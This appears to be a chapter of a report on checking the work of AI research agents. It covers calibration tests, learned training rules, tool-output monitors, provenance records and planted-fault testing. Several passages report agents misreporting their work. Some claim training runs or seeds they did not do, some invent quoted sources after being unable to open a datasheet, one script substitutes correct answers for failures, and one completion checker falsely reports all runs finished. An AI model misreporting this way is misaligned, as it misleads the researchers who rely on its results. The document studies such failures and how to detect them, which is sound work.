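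Some reports were wrong because the agent had tested a property that the software was never meant to have. For example, the agent expected a function that calculates the date of Easter to always return a Sunday. For the Julian calendar, the function sometimes returned another day, and its maintainers explained that this was intended because the calendar systems differ.

### Recovering a known signal

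An agent can also create data with a known answer and check whether its analysis finds that answer. The test that exposed the fault in the brain-imaging software AFNI used real scans with no signal in them, whereas this one adds a known signal. For example, before CMBAgent estimated the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198, it could have simulated the rotation of a galaxy of known mass, added realistic noise, and checked whether its fit returned that mass.

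A single test of this kind can mislead when the analysis produces a range of values. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. It combines the prior with the data to get a *posterior*, which describes which values are plausible afterwards. Software usually returns the posterior as a list of random samples.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, show the problem with a simple model. A quantity has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement of it has an error with variance 1. Suppose the true value is 0 and the measurement happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior then has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the true value lies 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the code mistakenly uses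 10 for both variances, the mean is still 1.05 but the standard deviation is 2.24, and the true value lies only 0.5 standard deviations away. The faulty code appears to have done better. (The paper gives the standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, but those are the variances.)

Their solution, *simulation-based calibration*, repeats the test for many true values:

1. Draw a true value θ from the prior.
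2. Simulate a data set using θ.
3. Give the data to the software and collect *L* samples from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the samples are smaller than θ. This count, the rank, is a whole number from 0 to *L*.
5. Repeat many times and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the software is correct, the true value θ and the *L* samples all come from the same distribution for any given data set. The true value is therefore equally likely to take any of the *L* + 1 possible ranks among the samples, and the plot should be flat. Talts and colleagues mostly used 100 samples and 10,000 repetitions, so each rank should have occurred about 99 times.

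The shape of the plot gives a clue to the fault. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside them too often and ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, ranks pile up in the middle. If the samples are consistently too high, low ranks are too common.

Talts and colleagues tried the method on known problems. When they fitted a model with a prior ten times narrower than the one behind the data, ranks piled up at both ends as expected. ADVI, a fast approximate method, was strongly biased even for the slope of a simple regression. INLA, another approximate method, had a slight bias in a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, which was visible in a cumulative version of the plot but not in the ordinary one.

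Correct software can also fail the test. Many samplers produce each sample by modifying the previous one, so neighbouring samples are alike, which also makes ranks pile up at the ends. Keeping only widely spaced samples, such as every tenth, prevents this. Scientists now use the test in ordinary research. For instance, *Modelling variability power spectra of active galaxies from irregular time series* (2025) reports using it to check two samplers, which agreed in most cases.

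The main practical drawback is that the agent has to run the analysis hundreds or thousands of times before it looks at the real data. It can do these runs in parallel, and Talts and colleagues note that even a few will reveal gross errors.

A more basic limitation is that the method tests the calculation but cannot show whether the model suits the real world, because the simulated data come from the same model that the software fits. If an agent makes the same mistake in the simulator and the fitting code, the two errors may cancel. Software that ignored the data and returned samples from the prior would also produce a flat plot, because the true values come from the prior too. An agent can rule this out by checking that the posterior usually narrows as it supplies more data.

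### Rules learned from sound training runs

When no theory supplies a rule, software can infer one from runs that went well. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that does this for neural network training. TrainCheck monitors which library functions the program calls, how the network's weights change, and other lower-level events, rather than the loss.

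TrainCheck starts with a few rule templates, such as "two variables always have equal values" or "certain functions always run in a certain order." It fills in each template with variables and functions from the example runs, then sorts the cases by whether the candidate rule held. If it finds a condition that separates the two groups, it keeps the rule and applies it only under that condition. Otherwise, it discards the rule.

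A fault in the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, shows why the conditions matter. The training took three and a half months on 384 graphics processors. Large layers were split between processors, but each processor held a full copy of some small ones. The DeepSpeed library was supposed to limit the size of every update to the weights. For the copied layers, a bug made it apply the limit on the first processor only, so the copies slowly diverged. Loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed the fault after ten days, while investigating another error.

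A rule that copies of a layer must stay identical would have caught the BLOOM fault. In TrainCheck's example runs, pairs of weights that differed outnumbered matching pairs 38 to 1, because most layers are split and their parts are supposed to differ. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded this one. TrainCheck found that the matching weights were all labelled as not split, so it applied the rule only to weights with that label. It learned the rule from a run on just two processors. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault, the limit on updates first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third.

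The team reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. One was the familiar fault in which several data-loading workers use the same random numbers. Methods based on loss and accuracy detected two of the 20, and a checker for array shapes detected one. TrainCheck missed a miscalculation that ended training too early and a fault that left some weights out of a saved model. Both involved variables it does not track.

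TrainCheck also helped diagnose six bugs with unknown causes. In one case, a network stopped learning when its user moved the training to several processors. The rules that the training broke showed that the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights, was not changing them. The user had set up the optimizer before the library replaced the original weights with new ones, so it was still working on the old ones.

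On 63 training programs with no known bugs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate stayed below 2 percent when it had learned from five or six similar programs. But six programs can yield about 3,000 rules, so even a low rate can mean dozens of false alarms. For the network that stopped learning, 48 of 100 alarms were irrelevant, many of them raised because the program never called a function that this type of network does not need. Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping only about 100 of the most important rules. Checking that many typically slows training by less than 2 percent.

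Rules learned this way can be wrong if the example runs are faulty. TrainCheck infers its rules from tutorials and official examples, and one of PyTorch's tutorials used to contain the fault with repeated random numbers. A tool that learned only from such runs would treat the repetition as normal. And if a calculation is wrong in the same way on every processor, the copies will still match.

### Rules learned from a tool's earlier answers

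*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) applies a similar idea to the tools that agents call. Its software looks for patterns in the results of tool calls recorded during tasks that ran normally. It accepts a pattern as a rule only if the pattern held in every recorded case and there were enough cases.

| Type of rule | Evidence required | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A field repeats part of the request | At least 2 calls | The flight number differs from the one requested |
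| A number is positive | At least 3 values | A negative price |
| A field takes one of a few values | At least 4 values, no more than 8 of them different | A currency that never appeared before |
| Two numbers have a fixed linear relation | At least 4 pairs, with at least 3 different values | A subtotal that no longer fits the number of items |
| One date does not come after another | At least 2 pairs | An end date before the start date |

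Other rules cover missing fields and values of the wrong type. The software derived 15,041 rules from 400 normal tasks in under two seconds, without calling a language model. Some rules can only be coincidences. For example, a rule that a subtotal depends on the number of items in a fixed way holds only as long as every item costs the same.

If a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes the result on unchanged, with a note that identifies the violation and lists tools the agent could try next, usually the original tool and some substitutes. The agent may ignore the note.

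Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on 80 difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark that corrupts tool results. Two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models completed 10.9 percent of the tasks without the monitor and 28.1 percent with it. All of the agents had instructions to consider whether tool outputs made sense, so the monitor's notes helped beyond this general advice.

Further experiments with the two DeepSeek models show where the gain came from. The researchers attached a general warning to every tool result, whether or not it was corrupted:

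| What the agent received | Tasks completed, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| No warning | 29 |
| A general warning | 30 |
| A general warning and a list of tools to try | 43 |

The warning did not help without the list. Describing the violation did not measurably help either. In another test, where every note included the list, agents completed 40 of 114 tasks with a precise description and 43 with a general caution. The timing of the note made no clear difference: agents completed 33 tasks when it came with the corrupted result and 32 when it came with the next uncorrupted one. These tests were too small to detect differences of less than about 18 percentage points, so a description may still help.

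This is probably because the list shows the agent where to get a second value to compare with the result. The learned rules mainly reduce the number of warnings. Each model gets about 600 when every result has a warning, and between 80 and 91 with the rules.

The corrupted results in ToolMaze may have suited the monitor's rules, so Panthi and Abdelfattah also tried faults based on the incidents in *When Errors Become Narratives*, the eight-week study of one agent system. Whoever designed these faults had not seen the rules. The monitor detected 46 percent of them in the runs with the smaller DeepSeek model. It caught 83 percent (25 of 30) of the faults that affected structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 22 percent (6 of 27) of those inside plausible text. It missed all eight truncated results, which is a serious gap because truncated and degraded results led to the most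 confident wrong answers in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues.

The monitor did not raise the completion rate on these faults. The benchmark scored most tasks as successful despite the fault. Even when a corrupted value demonstrably spread to a later step or the final answer, it scored about two thirds of the runs as successful, so a completion rate can hide wrong results.

False alarms were rare but did some harm. In 114 runs without any fault, the monitor issued 16 false warnings. Agents completed 74 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor, and five others succeeded only without it.

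### Checks that agents write for their own programs

An agent that writes an analysis program can also write checks to run alongside it. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied whether such checks work. Agents wrote programs for five settings: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated online service whose need for computing power varies over time, and AppWorld, a set of simulated applications from which the program compiles a daily report. The agents improved the programs over many trial runs and had instructions to write down what each rule relied on and to check it continually.

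The researchers then changed something in the environment, such as the meaning of a field in an application's response, and ran the finished programs without the agents. They counted a program as failed if it kept less than half of its original performance. They counted the failure as missed if the program's checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the main set of programs using the model GPT-6.1 Sol. Its checks missed 52 percent of the failures in Seaquest, 55 percent in Kangaroo, 64 percent in the online service and 89 percent in AppWorld. They caught all eight failures in Craftax. The estimates are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. For example, the plausible range for Seaquest is 32 to 71 percent.

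In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board went up by one whenever the submarine touched a diver. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never touched one again, so the check had nothing to test, and the program went from 3.6 rescues per game to none without raising an alarm. A research program could fail in the same way if it validated every record a database returned and the database returned none.

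A much simpler alarm, set to go off when the number of successes fell below half its usual level, would have worked better. It missed only 7 to 9 percent of the failures in Seaquest, Kangaroo and the online service. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired at least nine tenths of the failures the checks had missed in the three settings where they tested this.

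Cao and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions for new programs. It said that the program would run alone, that only an alarm from its own checks could call the agent back to repair it, and that a false alarm would call the agent for nothing. They expected Codex to go on missing many failures, but its misses almost disappeared. Three open models did not show the same improvement:

| Setting and agent | Failures missed, standard instructions | Failures missed, purpose explained | False alarms, standard instructions | False alarms, purpose explained |
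|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, Codex | 69% | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| AppWorld, Codex | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| AppWorld, Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 51% | 87% | 50% | 13% |
| AppWorld, gemma-4-31B | 86% | 100% | 14% | 0% |

The false alarm rate is the share of runs in an unchanged environment that raise an alarm. It explains why Mistral-Medium-3.5 seems to get worse. Half of its original programs raised an alarm every day, so their alarms counted as detections of failures that had not triggered them.

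In Seaquest, all 16 new Codex programs checked that rescues kept happening within a certain time. Without these checks, they would have missed 70 percent of the failures, about as many as before. In AppWorld, a program cannot check directly whether its report is correct, so Codex wrote checks that compared different ways of getting the same information. For example, asking an application for a filtered list should give the same entries as fetching the whole list and then filtering it. This kind of check, called a metamorphic relation, could expose a search limited to 1,000 records.

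The standard instructions in AppWorld already stated that the program would run unattended and that a failed check would raise an alarm. The new paragraph mainly added that nobody would repair the program unless a check failed, so the checks should fail whenever the report could no longer be correct, whatever the reason. A researcher can easily give an agent the same explanation, but the evidence that it works comes from one agent in two settings.

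Asking an agent for more checks can produce many false alarms. When Cao and colleagues told Codex to record every kind of object in Seaquest and the normal range of every number, the resulting monitors caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 99.8 percent of the games in which nothing had changed.

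## What can provenance records show about a wrong result?

A failed check shows that something is wrong, but rarely where the fault is or which other results it affected. To find out, an agent needs provenance records that show how each result was made.

### What a useful record holds

| What to record | Example of what it can explain |
|---|---|
| A hash of each input file | The data changed between two runs |
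| Versions of the code, compiler and libraries | Brain measurements moved after a FreeSurfer upgrade |
| Processor and operating system | The Willoughby–Hoye scripts gave different chemical shifts on different systems |
| Random seeds | Two runs differ only by chance |
| Parameters, including defaults | CMBAgent left out `raw_cl=True` |
| Each tool call with its raw output | A wrapper dropped rows before the agent saw them |
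| Links from each output to its inputs | One faulty file fed several later results |

A *hash* is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character in the file gives a different hash, so an agent can compare hashes to confirm that two runs used the same data without keeping two copies.

A provenance record should include default settings, because a list of only the settings that CMBAgent chose would have looked normal. It also has to capture raw output before the wrapper shortens it, or it will be missing the same rows as the agent's copy.

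The standard format for these links is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file or a number. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as running a script. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software that is responsible for an activity. Named relations record that an activity *used* one entity, that another entity *was generated by* that activity, and that the activity *was associated with* an agent. These records form a graph that a program can search.

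PROV predates research agents, so it has no special types for prompts or model responses. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension from a team led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, adds them. It puts an AI agent's prompts, model calls and tool calls in the same graph as the ordinary steps of a scientific workflow. A user can then trace a bad decision back to the prompt and data behind it, and forward to the steps that relied on it.

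Code written by an AI also needs a provenance record. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for keeping one and tries them on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium moves through the materials of fusion reactors. With every change, developers must note how much the AI contributed, link to a description of the change's purpose and store a readable log of the AI session. The project rejects changes that lack this information. The log cannot replace the saved code, because the same prompts may produce different code next time.

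Agents often keep poor records even when told to keep good ones. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Their instructions listed the files to submit with each follow-up, such as a plan dated before the experiments or a training log for each random seed. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions.

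### One wrong temperature

Suppose an agent reports that a lake's average surface temperature last summer was 17.3 °C, and a local bulletin gives 18.0 °C. The agent has kept this record:

| Output | Step that made it | Input |
|---|---|---|
| `raw.csv`, 92 daily readings | Download | Data service |
| `clean.csv`, 85 readings | `clean.py`, version 16 | `raw.csv` |
| Average temperature, 17.3 °C | `average.py`, version 3 | `clean.csv` |
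| Days above 25 °C, 0 | `hotdays.py`, version 2 | `clean.csv` |
| Total rainfall, 210 mm | `rain.py`, version 5 | `rain.csv` |

The agent traces the number by following the links backwards. The 85 readings in `clean.csv` do average 17.3 °C, so the averaging step is sound. The 92 readings in `raw.csv` average 18.0 °C, so the cleaning step caused the difference. It removed seven readings, all above 25 °C.

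The agent next looks for the change in `clean.py` that did this. It reruns version 1 on the same raw file and gets 18.0 °C, so the change came somewhere between versions 2 and 16. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes four runs:

| Version tested | Average | First version with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.0 °C | Between 9 and 16 |
| 12 | 17.3 °C | Between 9 and 12 |
| 10 | 18.0 °C | 11 or 12 |
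| 11 | 17.3 °C | 11 |

Programmers call this *bisection*, and the version control program Git can automate it. For *n* candidate versions it takes about log₂ *n* runs, so ten runs are enough for 1,000 versions. In this example, version 11 introduced a rule that discards readings above 25 °C as sensor errors.

Finally, the agent follows the links forwards from every output of version 11 or later to list the results that depend on them. The list includes the average and the number of hot days but not the rainfall. The fault lowered the average by only 0.7 °C, but it removed every hot day from the count, so the agent would have missed the more serious error if it had corrected only the average, which looked wrong. Such a list could have helped chemists with the Willoughby–Hoye scripts. Nobody could establish how many studies were affected in that case because papers rarely named the operating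 system.

Bisection finds the version where a result changed, but that change may be a correction. Bisecting the versions of AFNI, for example, would lead to the 2015 change in cluster thresholds, when its developers removed the fault. The method also assumes that the result changed only once and that the agent can still run the old versions, which it usually can't with a hosted service. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a hosted model that stopped making proper tool calls after its operators changed the server software, although every request still returned a success code. Ye and Lin could see the change in their log of tool calls, but they could not repeat their earlier runs on the new server.

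The forward list is only as complete as the recorded links. If an agent reads 17.3 on the screen and types it into its next script, the record doesn't link that script to the source of the number, and the search will miss everything the script produced.

### A rule for reported numbers

An agent can keep a good record and still report a number that has nothing to do with it. Zhou built a rule against this into auto_research, the pipeline for X-ray astronomy. Before an agent can finish a task, a program called the validator checks the numbers in its report. It admits a number only if at least one of these conditions holds:

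- the number appears in the recorded output of a tool from the pipeline's toolkit, and the report cites that output;
- the number appears in the research request;
- the report gives the number's location in a published paper.

Each tool in the toolkit either was written by a person or passed automatic tests and a code review by a second model. Numbers from web pages, failed tool calls and runs on synthetic data do not count, nor does anything a tool calculated from them. The validator also compares the hash of each cited output with the recorded hash. If a report fails, the agent gets it back with the reasons.

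Numbers from the shell, where an agent can run any command, do not count either. In one test, an agent used the shell to calculate two quantities that no tool in the toolkit could provide. The agent in charge of the analysis left them out because the calculation had not subtracted the background, and the final report listed both as not measured.

The validator does not look up numbers that a report attributes to a published paper, because text extracted from PDF files is unreliable, so an agent could give a false location for one of these numbers and still pass.

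A more basic problem is that a number can come from an approved tool and still be wrong. Zhou reports two such errors in the trusted part of the toolkit. An indexing error in a human-written helper function made it drop one of the telescope's three detector units. The code also added uncertainties where it should have added variances, which are squared uncertainties. Two independent uncertainties of 3 and 4 combine to √(3² + 4²) = 5, but adding them directly gives 7.

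Neither error would necessarily look odd. Leaving out one of three similar detectors removes about a third of the data but barely changes a ratio such as the degree of polarization. The validator would have accepted the results because they came from a toolkit tool. A log of the tool calls might not have revealed the fault either, because it would show data from three detectors going in and one result coming out, but not that the function had skipped some of the data. A person noticed the problem and reported it, and the coding agent fixed it and added a test.

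Traceable numbers can also contain an unexplained bias. When the pipeline repeated published measurements of Cygnus X-1, a black hole and its companion star, all 14 results agreed with the published values within three standard deviations. But the ten results for the degree of polarization and its slope with energy were all too low, by up to 2.4 standard deviations. The pipeline reported the pattern but did not find the cause. A paper on a related pipeline traced it to the way the analysis weights individual X-ray detections.

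### Real numbers in the wrong place

Zhou also acknowledges that the validator confirms only that a number appears somewhere in the cited output, which may contain hundreds of other numbers. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues measured how often agents take a number from the wrong place in *Beyond fabrication* (2026). They selected 256 numbers from 18 of the papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark and searched the agents' files for the source of each. Of the 211 that were results, 53 did not have the right source.

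Only six of those 53 numbers had no source in the files. The other 47 were real values that belonged to something else. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its method, but in the files this was the standard deviation of a different experiment. Another reported a "multiplier" of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

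Searching the files for the reported value would therefore have caught only 3 of the 53 unsupported numbers. The files hold so many values that even deliberately wrong numbers matched one 87 percent of the time. Zhou's rule requires the number to appear in the particular output that the report cites, which makes a false match less likely but still possible.

To do better, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the label of the matching value in the files. If C is the set of words in the paper and E is the set of words in the label and file path, the score is

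s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

The score is high if the two sets share many words. The program then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers, called decoys. It certifies the original number only if that number's score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

In one paper, the sentence "half-chain entropy rises ... to 0.8749 bits" matched a stored value of 0.87487 labeled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified it. A reported result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in another agent's files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

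Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 had the right source. Of the 126 it did not certify, 80 were also properly supported, so a missing certificate is poor evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same candidate matches, accepted 95 percent of the supported numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, whereas the program accepted only seven of those. The two work best together, and when tested on numbers not used in tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were correct.

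One person did most of the labelling. When they relabelled 20 numbers, they changed five labels, all to "wrong source". The count of misattributions may therefore be somewhat low.

The program has to guess a number's source from nearby words because the agents did not record it. An agent could instead save the run, file and field that each number came from as it writes the paper. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Yin and colleagues proposed such a log in 2026 but did not build a program to check a paper against it.

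### What a reader of the paper cannot see

Lee and colleagues had an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, compare each of the 135 papers with the code and logs behind it. The judge found that 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Many papers had more than one of these problems.

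These problems may not be visible in the manuscript. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give examples from the judge's explanations. One agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 passes through the data when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds after running nine. In each case, the reported and actual numbers are equally believable to someone who has only the paper. The benchmark did not include a judge who saw only the manuscripts, so it does not measure how many of the 114 such a judge would have caught.

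The figure of 114 also depends on the passing standard and which model judged the papers. A paper failed if it missed a single criterion. If meeting 90 percent of the criteria had been enough, 104 would have failed. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the same 30.

Records of completed work can also look complete when some planned work never started. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, using the list of experiments in the launch script. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned runs were missing. Comparing the runs with the original plan would have revealed the missing ones.

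A larger project offers some evidence on what reviewers miss when they read only the text. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, attributes the project's preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, to Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors and dates it to 19 November 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, sharing their code and data, and reviewing one another's work. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents recalculated headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

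Running the reviewers' criticisms as code gave much less favourable results. A guest editor at the agents' journal turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of these, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned the study's main conclusion. These figures do not show that half the studies were wrong, because several criticisms may concern the same study and reviewers presumably aimed at weak points.

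The recalculations could succeed even though the conclusions were overturned, because a recalculation tests whether a number follows from a saved file, while the scripts tested whether the conclusion survived a particular objection. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from a rate-limited service and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger could still link every point on that graph to a genuine file.

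Reviewers who saw only the text identified the flaw in 11 of 16 defective drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. An agent that read the code of three other submissions found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

### Logs of the tools an agent used

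A log of tool calls can reveal a defective run even when the answer is right. Ye and Lin, of the chip maker Infineon, tested models for a company agent that extracts values from the datasheets of electronic components. They found that one model had given correct values without opening any datasheet and had invented the passages it quoted as sources.

The cause was a setting meant to keep answers in a fixed format. The server blocked every token that did not fit the format, including the token that begins a tool call. The model therefore could not read the document and filled in the form without it. A test that compared the answers with the datasheet counted these runs as successes.

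Ye and Lin wrote two rules based only on which tools an agent called. One flags runs in which the agent never opened any part of the datasheet. The other flags runs in which the agent opened the datasheet but never searched the text or extracted a table, as it would need to do to check the datasheet again.

To test the rules, Ye and Lin planted 50 faults by withholding either the tools for opening the document or those for the second look. The rules detected all 50, but as they point out, this was certain because they had removed exactly the tools the rules check for. The test therefore doesn't show how well the rules detect other faults.

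The rules also raised no false alarms in 207 sound runs. But those runs reused the same 25 values, so Ye and Lin calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11 percent per value. All 207 runs used a search or table tool at least once, which suggests that the second rule flags a run only when something has gone badly wrong.

A more realistic fault leaves the tools working but supplies the wrong content. In another 100 runs, Ye and Lin made every tool return either nothing or text from a different component's datasheet. The agents mostly declined to answer, but the eight answers they gave were all wrong. Six were faithful readings of the wrong datasheet. The list of tool calls in such a run looks normal, so neither rule can detect the fault.

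Comparing the content worked better. Ye and Lin searched the intended datasheet for the passage the agent had quoted. The agent had stored a quotation in 11 of the runs with the wrong datasheet, and none of the 11 passages appeared in the intended one.

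## How can planted faults show whether the checks work?

If a check has never raised an alarm, either the tools were sound or the check cannot detect their faults. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's tools are faulty, and a check catches 90 percent of faulty tools with no false alarms. A tool that passes then has a 1.1 percent chance of being faulty. If the check catches only 10 percent of faulty tools, the chance is 9.1 percent, only slightly below the original 10 percent. Both checks would pass most tools, so the agent needs to test them on tools it knows are faulty.

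Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, gives an example from an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft in a holding pattern fly a racetrack-shaped path whose width is twice their turning radius. One test checked that the simulated width was within 6 percent of the expected width. Changing a speed in the program from 230 to 200 knots made the pattern 24 percent narrower, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the program's own turning-radius function, at the same wrong speed. No amount of extra test data would have exposed the fault. When Canedo took the expected value from the published flight procedure instead, the test caught 8 more of 46 deliberate changes to the code.

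### Mutation testing

Canedo was using *mutation testing*. A program makes one small change to the code, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. The tests catch the mutant if at least one fails. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests catch, and each mutant they miss shows a particular gap in the tests. For example, a test that scales the data misses the faulty variance routine that divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1, but a test that duplicates the data catches it.

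Canedo had written 12 sets of tests for general properties of the simulator, such as the order of the phases in a landing approach. Out of 366 mutants, these tests caught only three that the older, handwritten tests had missed, while the handwritten tests caught 64 that the new ones missed. The new tests were less thorough than they had looked, though the numbers may not apply elsewhere because one person wrote all the tests for one system.

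A perfect score is often impossible because some mutants behave exactly like the original. Replacing `>` with `>=` changes nothing if the two values are never equal. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that 5 to 20 percent of mutants are of this kind, and no general method can identify them all. Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing, since every mutant needs its own test run. Developers can still benefit from testing only a selection of mutants. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants at Google and found that developers who used the method wrote more tests and left fewer mutants uncaught.

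### Replaying a run with one altered response

To test an agent instead of a program, an experimenter can alter what a tool returns. But an agent may behave differently in two runs for many reasons, including new data from its tools. *AgentCheck*, a workbench for testing agents published in July 2026, removes most of these differences by recording and replaying the tools' responses:

1. Run the agent with working tools and record every response.
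2. Run it again on the same task, replaying the recorded responses but altering one of them. If the agent makes a call that is not in the recording, send it to the real tool.
3. Add a safeguard, such as an automatic retry, and run the agent a third time with the same altered response.

The suite has ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types. The five agents tested, most of them running on older or smaller models, passed between 77 and 105 of the 120 scenarios. On average, they passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten scenarios for each type of tool-execution fault, such as a timeout or denied access. The averages were 4.2 to 5.2 for outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The tool's response included the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current.

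Replaying the same fault with and without a safeguard shows whether the safeguard works. For an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, automatic retries raised the number of timeout scenarios passed from three to ten. Retries did not help with outdated data, because an outdated value does not trigger a retry. The agent passed four of those scenarios without retries and three with them. A replay confirms a fix only for one fault in one scenario, and the test suite never combines faults.

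### Sixty-five defects in an astronomy toolkit

Zhou planted faults to test a whole system of checks. In auto_research, the pipeline for X-ray astronomy, a coding agent writes new tools, which must pass automatic checks before entering the toolkit. The checks run each tool's tests twice, look for missing files, and scan the text for 35 phrases that often accompany invented data, such as "fake data" and "placeholder". A model from a different provider then reviews the code. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer, Zhou inserted 65 defects into copies of the toolkit and submitted 69 changes without a planted defect.

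| Type of defect | Planted | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by review | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a banned phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, without a banned phrase | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tool's own test exposes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tool's own test misses | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
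| Hidden limit, such as incomplete input treated as complete | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect designed to evade the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

The wrong results included a reversed sign, degrees confused with radians, and bins shifted by half their width. Zhou planted four of these errors twice, once with a test that exposed the error and once with a test that did not. The automatic checks stopped all four errors when the test exposed them and none when it did not. The checks depend on the tests that come with a tool, and in ordinary use the coding agent writes both the tool and its tests.

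Zhou also repeated the benchmark with one check disabled at a time. Without the phrase scan, or without the tool's own tests, the reviewer caught every defect that the disabled check would have stopped. Without the review, 46 defects got through. The automatic checks were therefore redundant on this benchmark, though they use few resources and can make a review unnecessary. The reviewer missed only one defect in the main run, and caught it in both runs with an automatic check disabled. The code was the same each time, so a single verdict from the reviewer depends partly on chance.

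The detection rate of 46 out of 47 comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 99.9 percent. Also, 11 of the 15 wrong results that the tests missed came from errors that reviewing models had already caught during the pipeline's real work. Those reviewers were OpenAI models too, so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably well placed to recognise such errors. It named the planted defect in 44 of its 46 rejections, so it usually objected for the right reason.

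GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes. Zhou compared eight models from five providers as reviewers, and they caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects and rejected 0 to 40 of the sound changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most sound changes. In all 113 of their false rejections, they judged the tests inadequate, and most of these objections identified real weaknesses in the tests or the code. Their verdicts varied when Zhou submitted the same sound package ten times.

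Strict review can reduce the number of results a pipeline reproduces. The coding agent has five attempts at each tool by default. In one attempt to reproduce published measurements of a black hole system, the reviewer rejected all five versions of a tool, and the pipeline recovered only 8 of the 14 results.

### What a rejection is worth

Suppose that 1,000 tools reach this reviewer and 5 percent of them are defective. At the rates that Zhou measured, the reviewer would sort them as follows:

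| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Sound | 551 | 399 | 950 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Only 49 of the 600 rejected tools, or about 8 percent, are defective. An accepted tool has a 0.3 percent chance of being defective, compared with 5 percent before the review. Acceptance is therefore strong evidence that a tool is sound, while rejection is weak evidence that it is not. In general, the share of rejections that concern a defective tool is

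*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

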